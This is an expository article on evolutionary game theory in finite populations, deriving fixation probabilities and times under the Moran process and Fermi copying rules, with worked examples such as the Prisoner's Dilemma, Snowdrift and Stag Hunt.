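# Fixation of competing strategies in finite populations: what evolutionary game models predict, and when selection can be told from drift

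## Games, selection and chance in a population of limited size

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which the success of each behavior depends on how common the others are. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, list among its subjects the competition of species, the struggle between viruses and cells, and the spread of ideas among people. Suppose only two behaviors, A and B, compete in a population of N individuals, and neither can return once it has died out. Eventually every member will behave the same way, an event geneticists call fixation.

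A strategy can take over the whole population through selection or neutral drift. Selection is a systematic difference in the chance of reproducing or being copied. Neutral drift is change in the shares of A and B due to random sampling alone, as when several people happen to copy the only person using A. A takeover is therefore weak evidence of selection unless we know how often drift alone would have produced one.

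In game theory, a strategy is a way of behaving, whether inherited or learned. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic interpretation from a cultural one. In the genetic interpretation, the genome determines an individual's strategy, and strategies spread because their bearers leave more offspring, as with competing strains of bacteria. In the cultural one, individuals imitate others who seem to be doing well. Neither requires players to reason about the game, and much of the mathematics is the same for both.

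### Payoffs and the four kinds of game

Individuals meet in pairs, and each earns a payoff that depends on its own strategy and its partner's. Four numbers describe the game:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

Let x be the share of the population that plays A. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (a "well-mixed" population), an A individual earns on average π_A = ax + b(1 − x), and a B individual earns π_B = cx + d(1 − x). Fitness, the propensity to reproduce or be copied, rises with payoff. In a population so large that chance averages out, the share of A then follows the replicator equation:

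dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)

A becomes more common when its payoff is higher than B's and less common when its payoff is lower. The change is faster when the payoff gap is wide and when both strategies are common. It stops when either strategy is absent, because individuals can then no longer copy that strategy.

The share at which A and B earn the same is the interior equilibrium:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

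It lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when each strategy does better against itself than the other does, or when each does worse. In the other two kinds of game, either one strategy always does better or the two always do equally well. The table gives an example of each of the four kinds.

| Game (A / B) | a | b | c | d | x* | Outcome under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | none | B takes over |
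| Snowdrift (shovel / sit) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | a lasting mix, two-thirds A |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 | A above three-quarters, B below |
| Neutral (Mouse / Retaliator) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | every share | no change |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator loses 1 and gives the partner 3. Defection earns one unit more whatever the partner does, so it dominates, even though each player would earn 2 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. The equation can be solved exactly for these payoffs. If cooperators start as half of the population, they make up less than 1% of it after five units of time. Their share never reaches zero, because in an infinite population it can keep shrinking for ever.

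In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Getting home is worth 4 to each, and shovelling reduces a driver's payoff by 2 if they do it alone or by 1 each if they share it. The best reply to a driver who shovels is to stay in the car, and the best reply to one who stays in the car is to shovel. Each strategy therefore does better when it is rare, and the population settles at x*. Biologists know the same structure as Hawk–Dove. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, simulated fights between animals that follow fixed rules, including "Hawk", which always attacks dangerously, and "Mouse", which never does and runs when attacked. Mouse averaged 29.0 against Mouse and 19.5 against Hawk, while Hawk averaged 80.0 against Mouse and −19.5 against Hawk, because fights between Hawks often cause injuries. With these payoffs, the formula for x*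 gives a stable mixture of about 43% Mouse and 57% Hawk.

In coordination games, by contrast, the mixed equilibrium is a tipping point. In a stag hunt, a stag hunter earns 4 with another stag hunter and nothing with a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 3 with either. Stag hunting takes over if more than three-quarters of the population hunt stag, and disappears if fewer do.

Maynard Smith and Price's payoff table includes an exactly neutral pair of strategies, Mouse and Retaliator. A Retaliator fights harmlessly unless attacked, so in a population of Mice and Retaliators nobody strikes a dangerous blow, and both sides receive a payoff of 29.0 in every contest. Under the replicator equation, any mixture of the two stays unchanged. Traulsen and Hauert remark that the neutral case is of limited interest under that equation, but in a finite population it is the baseline for judging all the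 others.

### Ten people copying at random

The textbook chapter *Moran Process* opens with a graduate reading group in which everyone cites the same textbook until one student starts citing a recent preprint. Suppose the group has ten members and neither source is better. At each step, one member is drawn at random as the model. A second random draw, also from all ten, picks the copier, who then cites whatever the model cites.

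With three preprint citers and seven textbook citers, the preprint gains a follower when the model cites the preprint and the copier cites the textbook. The chance of that is 3/10 × 7/10, or 21%. The preprint loses a follower when the roles are reversed, which is also a 21% chance. In the remaining 58% of cases nothing changes. Whatever the current number of preprint citers, it is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so it drifts at random.

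The group must eventually become uniform, even though nobody in it prefers either source. Once the count reaches zero, nobody is left to copy the preprint from, and once it reaches ten, nobody is left to copy the textbook from, so it stays there. Starting from five, the chance of five losses in a row is about 1 in 5,500, but the group gets another try every few steps, with no limit on the number of tries. It can also reach either end by other routes, which together are more likely.

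If each of the ten members starts with a different colour, and anyone who copies another member's citation also takes on that member's colour, one colour eventually covers the whole group. Copying does not depend on colour, so each colour has the same chance of taking over, 1/10. The neutral baseline is therefore that a lone newcomer in a population of N takes over with probability 1/N, and k individuals who share a strategy take over with probability k/N.

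Blythe and McKane derive the same fixation probability in a different way in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*. Random copying leaves the expected number of A individuals unchanged from one step to the next, and that number eventually reaches either N or 0. If A starts with k individuals and takes over with probability φ_k, the expected final number is N × φ_k. This must equal k, so φ_k = k/N.

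In one model, the whole population renews itself at once, like drawing N balls from a bag, noting each colour and putting the ball back each time. In another, individuals are replaced one at a time. In a population of ten, a lone newcomer with no selective advantage has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of vanishing in the first round of the first model, and a 9% chance of vanishing at the first step of the second. Its eventual chance of taking over is 10% in both.

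The argument also applies outside citations and genes. Blythe and McKane apply it to forests, where the offspring of a randomly picked tree fills each gap, and to language, where speakers choose between two ways of saying the same thing. The choice between variants is neutral only if no speaker attaches prestige to either one, which is a demanding condition.

Two strategies with the same payoffs against every opponent are not necessarily neutral in a finite population. Individuals do not play against themselves, so each A has one fewer A to meet than each B has. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) examined a game in which both strategies earn 3 against A and 1 against B. This game is exactly neutral in an infinite population, but in a finite one B has a small advantage because it meets A slightly more often.

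### Where the two pictures part

The replicator equation predicts that a neutral preprint that starts with 30% of citations will keep that share indefinitely. Among many reading groups of ten that each start with three members citing the preprint, about 30% end up citing only the preprint and about 70% only the textbook. The equation therefore predicts the average share across groups correctly, but not the outcome in any single group.

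The replicator equation also underestimates the chances of inferior newcomers, because it predicts that a dominated strategy always declines, however slight its disadvantage. In a finite population, such a strategy can take over by chance. Suppose a single newcomer has fitness 0.9 and everyone else has fitness 1. By the formula for constant fitness that Taylor and colleagues give (derived in general form in the next section), the newcomer takes over a population of ten with probability 6%, compared with 10% for a neutral newcomer. In a population of 100, the probability is about three in a million, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. The replicator equation's prediction is therefore a very good approximation for the population of 100 but a poor one for the population of ten.

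A third difference is how long strategies coexist. A Snowdrift mixture lasts forever under the replicator equation, but in a finite population random fluctuations eventually eliminate one strategy. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) describes a population that first behaves much as the equation predicts and only later reaches a uniform state. Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size and selection strength, so in large populations the takeover is certain but too slow to observe.

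The gap closes as N grows because each copying event moves the share of A by only 1/N, and the ups and downs increasingly cancel. Under the reading-group rule, a population of 100 that starts evenly split typically strays about 7 percentage points from the middle after 100 steps. A population of 10,000 strays about 0.7 points after 10,000 steps. Traulsen and Hauert simulated a game with a dominant strategy that began at 20%. Populations of 100 soon scattered widely around the predicted path, while populations of 10,000 stayed close to it.

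*Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) proves this link rigorously for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. But the limit depends on what else changes as the population grows. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) derives both the pure replicator equation and equations that retain random drift. Chance can therefore still matter in a large population if the advantage at stake is small enough.

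The word "drift" has two meanings in this literature, since many of its authors trained as physicists. When physicists write the process as an equation with noise, they call the average change caused by payoffs drift and the random spreading diffusion. Biologists call the average change selection and the random spreading drift. Drift in the biologists' sense gives a single neutral mutant a fixation probability of 1/N.

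### Where the ideas came from

The treatment of chance comes from genetics. In the 1930s, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright independently introduced the bag-of-balls model, in which each generation replaces the previous one all at once. Moran modified Wright's version in *Random Processes in Genetics* (1958) so that births and deaths happen one at a time. At each step of this model, now called the Moran process, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. The number of A individuals changes by at most one per step, which makes exact calculation much easier.

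In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura argued that neutral drift plays a far larger role in evolution than most biologists then thought. Kimura compared proteins across mammals and estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids changes about once in 28 million years, which implied roughly one substitution every two years across the whole genome. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could sustain only about one per 300 generations. To explain the difference, Kimura proposed that most substitutions are almost neutral and reach fixation by chance. In a population of N gene copies, N times as many neutral mutations arise as in one copy, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so N cancels and neutral substitutions accumulate at the mutation rate.

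Maynard Smith and Price introduced games to biology. They treated payoffs as contributions to reproductive success and looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population has adopted it. They also wrote that a mutant that does exactly as well as the residents will increase by genetic drift until its bearers often meet each other. This is too confident, because a neutral mutant is as likely to become rarer as more common, and in a large population it nearly always disappears.

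*Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) combined the two lines by putting game payoffs into the Moran process. It considered a Prisoner's Dilemma played repeatedly between the same partners, with "tit-for-tat" (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) facing "always defect". With ten rounds and the paper's standard payoffs, x* is 1/17. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat therefore dies out whenever it starts below about 6% of the population, as a single tit-for-tat player in a large population would. In the Moran process, however, the paper found that a single player's chance of taking over is greater than 1/N across an intermediate range of population sizes. The chance is lower in very small populations because helping a rival reduces the player's relative fitness too much, and in very large ones because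 tit-for-tat must spread to too many individuals before selection favours it.

They therefore proposed that selection favours A replacing B when a single A takes over with probability above 1/N, and opposes it when the probability is below 1/N. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), which applies evolutionary games to queues, still uses that criterion. Nowak and colleagues also introduced the selection strength, a parameter for how much the game contributes to fitness, written w in their paper and β in much of the later work. It changes only the speed at which a population moves in the replicator equation, but in a finite population it changes each strategy's chance of taking over.

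## The chance and the time of a takeover, derived step by step

To apply the 1/N criterion, we calculate a lone newcomer's chance of taking over when payoffs matter and compare it with 1/N, the chance under drift alone. One formula gives the newcomer's chance in every model where the number of A individuals changes by at most one per step. We can derive it in a few lines of algebra, and similar reasoning gives the average time a takeover lasts.

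### From a single step to a takeover

Let j be the number of A individuals. In each step, j rises by one with probability T⁺_j, falls by one with probability T⁻_j, and otherwise stays the same. Once j reaches 0 or N, it never changes again. This is called a birth–death process, and the Moran process and most copying rules are examples. The bag-of-balls model is not, because many individuals change at once. Traulsen and Hauert point out that its fixation probabilities have no exact formula.

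Write φ_j for the chance that A eventually takes over, given j A individuals now. After one step the population has j + 1, j − 1 or still j of them. The chance of a takeover now must equal the average of the chances from those three positions, weighted by how likely each one is:

φ_j = T⁺_j φ_{j+1} + T⁻_j φ_{j−1} + (1 − T⁺_j − T⁻_j) φ_j

Subtracting φ_j from both sides and regrouping gives

T⁺_j (φ_{j+1} − φ_j) = T⁻_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1})

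Each bracket is the amount by which one extra A individual raises the chance of a takeover. Let γ_j = T⁻_j / T⁺_j, the odds that the next change is a loss for A rather than a gain. By the equation, each increment is γ_j times the previous one. The first increment, φ_1 − φ_0, is φ_1, because a strategy that nobody uses cannot take over. The second is γ_1φ_1, the third is γ_1γ_2φ_1, and so on up to the last, φ_N − φ_{N−1}.

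Now add up all N increments. Every intermediate φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope to φ_N − φ_0, which is 1. This gives

φ_1 (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}) = 1

or, in compact notation,

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{j=1}^{k} γ_j)

For a larger starting group, the first k increments add up to

φ_k = φ_1 (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{k−1})

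When gains and losses are equally likely at every count, each γ_j is 1. The sum for φ_1 has N terms equal to 1, so φ_1 = 1/N and φ_k = k/N, the neutral baseline. The formula depends only on the ratio of losses to gains at each count, so a reading group whose count stays the same in most steps has the same fixation probabilities as one whose count changes every time, if the ratios are the same.

The increments also compare the two strategies directly. A lone B takes over a population of A individuals exactly when the other N − 1 fail to win, so ρ_B = 1 − φ_{N−1}, which is the last increment. Dividing it by ρ_A = φ_1 gives

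ρ_B / ρ_A = γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}

Traulsen and Hauert use this ratio to predict which strategy prevails when new variants arise rarely. If the product is below 1, the population spends more time all-A than all-B, because A takes over in fewer attempts than B does.

### Putting payoffs into the Moran process

Applying the formula to a game requires values for T⁺ and T⁻. Each A individual can meet j − 1 others of its kind and N − j B individuals, so the average payoffs are

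π_A = [a(j − 1) + b(N − j)] / (N − 1)

π_B = [cj + d(N − j − 1)] / (N − 1)

A second rule turns payoff into fitness. The simplest choice is f = 1 − β + βπ, which mixes a background fitness of 1 with the payoff. Fitness cannot be negative, so this rule limits the strength of selection, β. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, a lone cooperator earns −1 and has fitness 1 − 2β, so β cannot exceed 1/2. The alternative f = exp(βπ) is positive for any β. *Discrete Event Population Updates* uses a version of it to model people looking for a free seat in a library, whose fitness falls exponentially with the expected cost of the search.

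In the Moran process, each individual's chance of being the next parent is now proportional to its fitness, while replacement stays random:

T⁺_j = [j f_A / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)] × (N − j)/N

T⁻_j = [(N − j) f_B / (j f_A + (N − j) f_B)] × j/N

In the first line, the square bracket is the chance that the parent is an A, and the last fraction is the chance that the offspring replaces a B. The offspring can replace its own parent, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states, and then the count stays the same. Dividing the second line by the first cancels everything except the fitnesses, so γ_j = f_B/f_A.

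In a Stag Hunt with ten individuals, exponential fitness and β = 0.1, a hare hunter always earns 3 and a lone stag hunter earns nothing, so γ_1 = e^0.3, or about 1.35. With seven stag hunters, each earns 2.67, still less than a hare hunter, but with eight, each earns 3.11. The running product therefore rises to 3.21 at seven stag hunters and falls only to 3.00 at nine. The whole sum is 24.2, so a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 4.1%, compared with 10% for a neutral newcomer. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters is 3.00 times as likely to take over, at 12.4%, whereas the replicator equation predicts that neither can.

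### A newcomer with a constant advantage

Suppose that A's fitness is always r times B's, whatever the mix. Every γ_j is then 1/r, the sum is a geometric series, and the formula becomes

φ_k = (1 − r^−k) / (1 − r^−N)

This is the standard reference case. *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs* (Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo, 2026) compares it with models in which a mutant can replace several neighbours at once. With N = 100 and r = 1.1, a lone mutant takes over with probability 9.1%, about nine times the neutral 1%, but still fails ten times out of eleven. The table gives the takeover probability for other values of N and r.

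| Population | No advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A 1% advantage hardly changes the chance of a takeover among ten individuals but multiplies it by ten among a thousand, although the chance itself is smaller in the larger population. The 10% column stops falling once the population is reasonably large, because the outcome then depends on what happens while A is rare. Even with the 10% advantage, a lone newcomer has a 48% chance of disappearing before A increases in number. If A reaches 10 individuals in a population of 100, its chance of taking over is already 61%, and at 25 individuals it is 91%. A behavior with this advantage would need to appear 11 times, on average, for one appearance to lead to a takeover.

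The same reasoning applies to games. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, treated payoffs as fitness and found that in a very large population, a lone A whose strategy dominates B takes over with a probability close to 1 − d/b. Here b is A's payoff against B, and d is B's payoff against itself. Only the payoffs from meeting B matter because a rare A meets hardly anyone else. If b is just a little larger than d, the lone A usually disappears, however well A does once it is common.

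### Counting the steps

Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, distinguish two average times. The unconditional fixation time is the average number of steps from a newcomer's appearance until the population is uniform again, whichever strategy wins. The conditional fixation time is the average over only the cases in which the newcomer takes over. Dividing either time by N converts steps into generations, where one generation is the time in which each individual reproduces once on average.

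For a neutral newcomer in the Moran process, both follow from the time the population spends at each count. With j A individuals, the count goes up with probability j(N − j)/N² and goes down with the same probability. After a move up, the chance of reaching N without ever coming back to j is 1/(N − j), by the k/N rule applied to the stretch between j and N. After a move down, the chance of reaching 0 without coming back is 1/j. In any given step, the chance of leaving j for good is therefore

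[j(N − j)/N²] × [1/(N − j) + 1/j] = 1/N

So a population that reaches count j spends N steps there on average, including later returns.

A newcomer's descendants reach count j with probability 1/j, so averaged over all runs they spend N/j steps there. Summing over all counts gives the unconditional time, N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)). For N = 100 this is 518 steps, or 5.2 generations.

A neutral newcomer that takes over must pass through every count from 1 to N − 1. It spends an average of N steps at each, because the number of steps before the final departure from a count does not depend on whether that departure is upward or downward. The conditional time is therefore N(N − 1) steps, or N − 1 generations. For N = 100 that is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations, while newcomers that fail, as nearly all do, last 4.2 generations on average.

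The time of a takeover depends on the values of T⁺ and T⁻, while the chance depends only on their ratio. Altrock and Traulsen found that both neutral times double under the Fermi copying rule, which the next section covers, because an individual who compares itself with an equally successful one copies it only half the time.

An advantage usually shortens the process. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, the exact sum gives a conditional time of about 56 generations. Even an unlimited advantage cannot bring it below 5.2 generations, because as A spreads, more and more of its offspring replace other A individuals.

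### Why winners of unequal strength are equally fast

Antal and Scheuring proved that when a lone A takes over a population of B individuals, it needs the same average time as a lone B needs to take over a population of A individuals, even if selection favours one of the strategies. This holds in any two-strategy game and at any population size.

The proof pairs each path by which A takes over with an equally long path by which B does. During a successful takeover by A, the count of A rises from 1 to N. Dropping the last step, from N−1 to N, reversing the rest and adding a step from 1 to 0 gives the matching takeover by B. The rising path crosses each gap between neighbouring counts upward exactly once more than downward, so its probability is T⁺_1T⁺_2⋯T⁺_{N−1} multiplied by a factor for the back-and-forth moves and the idle steps. The reversed path has the same extra factor, but its main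 product is T⁻_1T⁻_2⋯T⁻_{N−1}. Every reversed path is therefore γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1} times as probable as its original, which is also the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A derived above. Because this ratio is the same for every path, takeovers by A and by B have the same distribution of durations, even when one is rarer than the other.

In the constant-advantage example, a newcomer with relative fitness 1/1.1 takes over a population of 100 about 7 times in a million. When it does, it takes 56 generations on average, the same as a newcomer with relative fitness 1.1. A disadvantaged strategy can take over only by luck, and it has to do so quickly, because a slow attempt gives selection time to eliminate it. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues credit the geneticists Maruyama and Kimura with first noticing this symmetry. They show that it breaks down when individuals replace only their neighbours on a network, unless the network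 is a ring or connects everyone to everyone.

### Quick takeovers and endless coexistence

Antal and Scheuring also worked out how the conditional time grows with population size, again using payoffs as fitness. "Grows like" means up to a constant factor.

| Kind of game | Conditional time in steps |
|---|---|
| Neutral | N(N − 1) |
| One strategy dominates | grows like N ln N |
| Coordination (Stag Hunt) | grows like N ln N |
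| Coexistence (Snowdrift) | grows exponentially with N |

In the first three rows, takeovers are short enough to observe, and selection shortens them more as the population grows. A takeover by a newcomer with a 10% advantage takes an average of 56 generations at N = 100, 107 at N = 1,000 and 155 at N = 10,000, compared with 99, 999 and 9,999 for a neutral newcomer.

Coordination games are in the fast group even though the newcomer starts below the tipping point. Few newcomers cross it, and the chance of crossing shrinks exponentially with N, but those that cross do so quickly. Antal and Scheuring computed exact times for about 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100, and no coordination game took longer than the neutral N(N − 1). Tit-for-tat against always-defect is a coordination game, so they conclude that when tit-for-tat does take over a group of defectors of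 suitable size, it does so quickly.

Under coexistence, selection pushes the population back toward the mixture from both sides, so a strategy can take over only if the population moves against selection until the other strategy is gone. In the Snowdrift game with exponential fitness and β = 1, a lone shoveller among 100 drivers who stay in their cars has an 86% chance of eventually taking over, but the average time is about 35 million generations, as estimated from Antal and Scheuring's formula. That is roughly 95,000 years if a generation lasts a day. In a population of 50, the average is about 12,000 generations, or 33 years.

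Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, describe how the population soon settles near the equilibrium mixture and fluctuates around it. In the example, about 65 of the 100 drivers shovel, give or take six. The coexistence ends only when a rare, large fluctuation carries the count to 0 or N. Once the population has settled, its starting mixture no longer affects when this happens, and the chance that it is still mixed declines like e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average waiting time. The expected remaining wait is therefore the same however long the population has been mixed.

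The payoffs, population size or available strategies will change long before 35 million generations have passed, and the model will then no longer apply. For the Snowdrift game at this population size and selection strength, the replicator equation's lasting mixture is the better prediction.

Small populations and equilibria near the edge are exceptions. Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*, note that if the equilibrium share is below 1/N or above 1 − 1/N, the game is formally a coexistence game but behaves as if one strategy dominated. Population structure matters too. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, found coexistence games on a ring in which the takeover time grows only as a power of N.

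### Favoured newcomers that take longer than neutral ones

A stronger advantage always makes a takeover more likely, but not always faster. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) showed in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* that a newcomer fitter than everyone else at every stage can need more time on average to take over than a neutral one. They called this stochastic slowdown.

The cause is easiest to see in a population of four that starts with one A. If the number of A individuals changes by one in every step and is equally likely to go up or down, A takes over with probability 25%, and its successful takeovers last 5 steps on average. If A is instead fully protected when only one A individual is left, so that the next step always goes up, and nothing else changes, A always takes over, but the average takeover lasts 9 steps.

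Protection changes which paths end in a takeover, but it does not slow down any particular path. In the neutral version, a population that falls back to a single A loses that A half the time, so most successful takeovers never fall back. On average, successful takeovers return to a single A only 0.5 times. With protection, the population can fall back repeatedly and A can still take over, so the average number of returns rises to 2. The average takeover time rises because it now includes slow paths that would have ended in extinction.

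The effect therefore requires A's advantage to be larger when A is rare than when it is common. The payoff difference π_A − π_B is linear in j, and its slope has the same sign as a − b − c + d. Altrock and Traulsen found that under weak selection, the conditional time depends, to a first approximation, on that slope alone. Selection lengthens takeovers if A's advantage shrinks as A spreads, and shortens them if the advantage grows. In the previous section's examples, a − b − c + d is −3 for the Snowdrift game, 4 for the Stag Hunt and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so weak selection slows takeovers in the first, speeds them up in the second and leaves them nearly unchanged in the third.

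In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, selection can slow a takeover. Altrock, Traulsen and Galla studied a lone defector among 19 cooperators, with payoffs that gave it an advantage of 4 per meeting with a cooperator but only 0.1 per meeting with another defector. A neutral takeover in a population of 20 takes 380 steps on average, 20 at each count from 1 to 19. Under weak selection, defectors that went on to take over passed through the low counts faster but spent longer near the end, where their advantage had almost disappeared. In total, the takeover took up to about 4% longer than a neutral one. Once β exceeded about 0.07, the time saved at the start outweighed the time lost at the end, and under very strong selection the takeover took about 71 steps.

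The delay can be much larger than 4% in other models. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen gave A an advantage only up to a certain count, beyond which the two strategies are equal, and found delays of up to 400%. The largest relative delay does not depend on population size N, but the range of selection strengths that produces any delay shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The effect also appears in the bag-of-balls model, so it does not depend on replacing individuals one at a time.

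In one coexistence game with 30 individuals, increasing the selection strength first lengthened takeovers, then shortened them to less than the neutral time, and then lengthened them without limit.

Altrock, Traulsen and Galla acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had yet found slowdown in a real system, and that there had been little reason to look. Slowdown is hard to detect because it requires selection so weak that chance still dominates each takeover, so only an average over many repetitions could reveal the delay.

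### The spread around the average

A single takeover may last far longer or shorter than the average. Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, calculated the distribution of conditional times for three kinds of game in a population of 100 that started with 10 A individuals, and checked the results against a million simulated runs per game. The distributions were wide and skewed, and the average described them badly.

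They also show why, using a theorem that they generalize. The time a lone newcomer needs to take over is the sum of independent random waits, each with its own average. For a neutral newcomer in a population of 100, these waits average 50 generations, 16.7, 8.3 and so on, and add up to 99. The first makes up about half of the total on average, and each wait is often much shorter than its average and sometimes several times longer. The standard deviation of the total is about 54 generations, and nine out of ten neutral takeovers last between roughly 40 and 200 generations. A newcomer with a 10% advantage takes 56 generations on average, which is well inside that range, so the length of one takeover is weak evidence about whether selection caused it.

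## Copying by pairwise comparison and the strength of selection

In the Moran process, selection acts through births, and everyone's fitness affects who reproduces next. A student deciding which source to cite, by contrast, may know only how one colleague has fared. Pairwise comparison models this situation. One individual compares its payoff with that of one other, then either copies the other's strategy or keeps its own.

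Each step begins with two random draws from the whole population, one for the copier and one for the model. The copier then adopts the model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − copier's payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule. The selection strength β is zero or positive and sets how much the payoff gap matters.

In the reading group of ten, three members again cite the preprint and seven the textbook, but citing the preprint now earns 0.5 more than citing the textbook, and β = 1. The chance that the copier cites the textbook and the model cites the preprint is still 21%. The copier then switches with probability 62%, so the preprint gains a follower in 13.1% of steps. The reverse pairing is just as likely, but the copier then switches with probability only 38%, so the preprint loses a follower in 7.9% of steps.

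The formula depends only on the product of β and the payoff gap. The last column of the table replaces the S-shaped curve with the straight line 1/2 + (β × gap)/4, which is tangent to the curve at a gap of zero.

| β × payoff gap | Copies a better-paid model | Copies a worse-paid model | Straight-line approximation (better-paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
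| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 75% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 175%, not a probability |

When β is zero, the copier adopts the model's strategy with probability one half, whatever the payoffs, and the population undergoes neutral drift. When β times the payoff gap is small, the probability is nearly linear in the gap, and an individual still copies a model with a lower payoff almost half the time. When β is very large, the copier nearly always adopts the strategy with the higher payoff and almost never the one with the lower payoff, even if the gap is small. The count then almost always moves in the direction that payoffs favour, though the timing of its moves is still random. If the payoffs are equal, the probability remains one half.

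### Roots in physics and economics

In physics, the Fermi function gives the chance that a particle occupies an energy level at a given temperature. In the copying model, selection strength corresponds to inverse temperature, so individuals copy at random when the temperature is high (weak selection) and strictly follow payoffs when it is low (strong selection).

The same curve also arises in economics. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied players on a lattice who interact only with their neighbours and occasionally revise their strategies, sometimes imperfectly. In the version now known as logit choice, a player picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the payoff it would bring against the neighbours' current behaviour). With two options, this reduces to the Fermi formula.

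In Blume's model, however, the payoff gap is between two options open to the same player, while in copying it is between two people. A player using logit choice can therefore take up an option that nobody currently uses, so no strategy ever disappears for good and fixation does not occur. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls such rules innovative and copying rules non-innovative. It also notes that choosing a best response demands more of the player, who must know all the options and how the others are behaving.

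The copying version comes from statistical physics. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), Szabó and Tőke placed cooperators and defectors on a grid. Each player added up the payoffs from games with its neighbours and with itself. A randomly chosen player then picked a random neighbour and copied its strategy with the Fermi probability, using a noise parameter K = 1/β. With K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 0.5 more with probability 99.3%.

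Szabó and Tőke introduced the noise to allow "irrational choices". In an earlier model without noise, small groups of defectors could survive in fixed places among cooperators even when the payoff for defecting was only slightly higher. With noise, these groups moved around, merged and sometimes vanished, so cooperation could take over the whole grid.

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) applied the rule to well-mixed populations, where they could calculate the chance of a takeover at any selection strength. In their version, when the two individuals have different strategies, A replaces B with the Fermi probability, and otherwise B replaces A. Altrock and Traulsen point out that this doubles the chance of a change at every step. Takeovers therefore need half as many steps but are just as likely.

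The rule is still widely used. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), for example, applies it to competing language models and compares a newcomer's chance of fixation with 1/N.

### A straight line instead of a curve

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, had used a simpler rule a year earlier. The copier adopts the model's strategy with probability

p = 1/2 + (w/2) × (model's payoff − copier's payoff) / (largest possible payoff difference)

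Here w lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the largest difference keeps p between 0 and 1 and makes the rule independent of the payoff scale, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the fraction unchanged. In a very large population the rule leads to the standard replicator equation, and w affects only the speed.

The Fermi rule leads instead to dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2), where tanh is nearly linear for small values and levels off at ±1 for large ones. At small β this is again the replicator equation, apart from speed. At large β the speed cannot exceed x(1 − x), because the strategy with the higher payoff already wins every comparison. The strength of the random fluctuations does not depend on β. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) shows that this is because the chances of copying in the two directions always add up to one, so payoffs affect which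 way the count moves but not how often.

To compare the linear and Fermi rules in a small population, we need to convert w into β. Wu, Altrock and colleagues showed in *Universality of weak selection* (2010) that, near neutrality, a smooth copying rule affects the chance of a takeover only through its slope where payoffs are equal, divided by the probability of copying there. By their formula, the linear rule acts like a Fermi rule with β = 2w / (largest payoff difference).

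In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1. The largest payoff difference is 3, so w = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.067. At these strengths, in a population of 20 where each individual earns its average payoff, a lone defector takes over with probability 9.2% under either rule. At w = 1, the strongest selection the linear rule allows, the probability is 54%. The Fermi rule has no upper limit on selection strength, and the probability approaches 100% as β grows.

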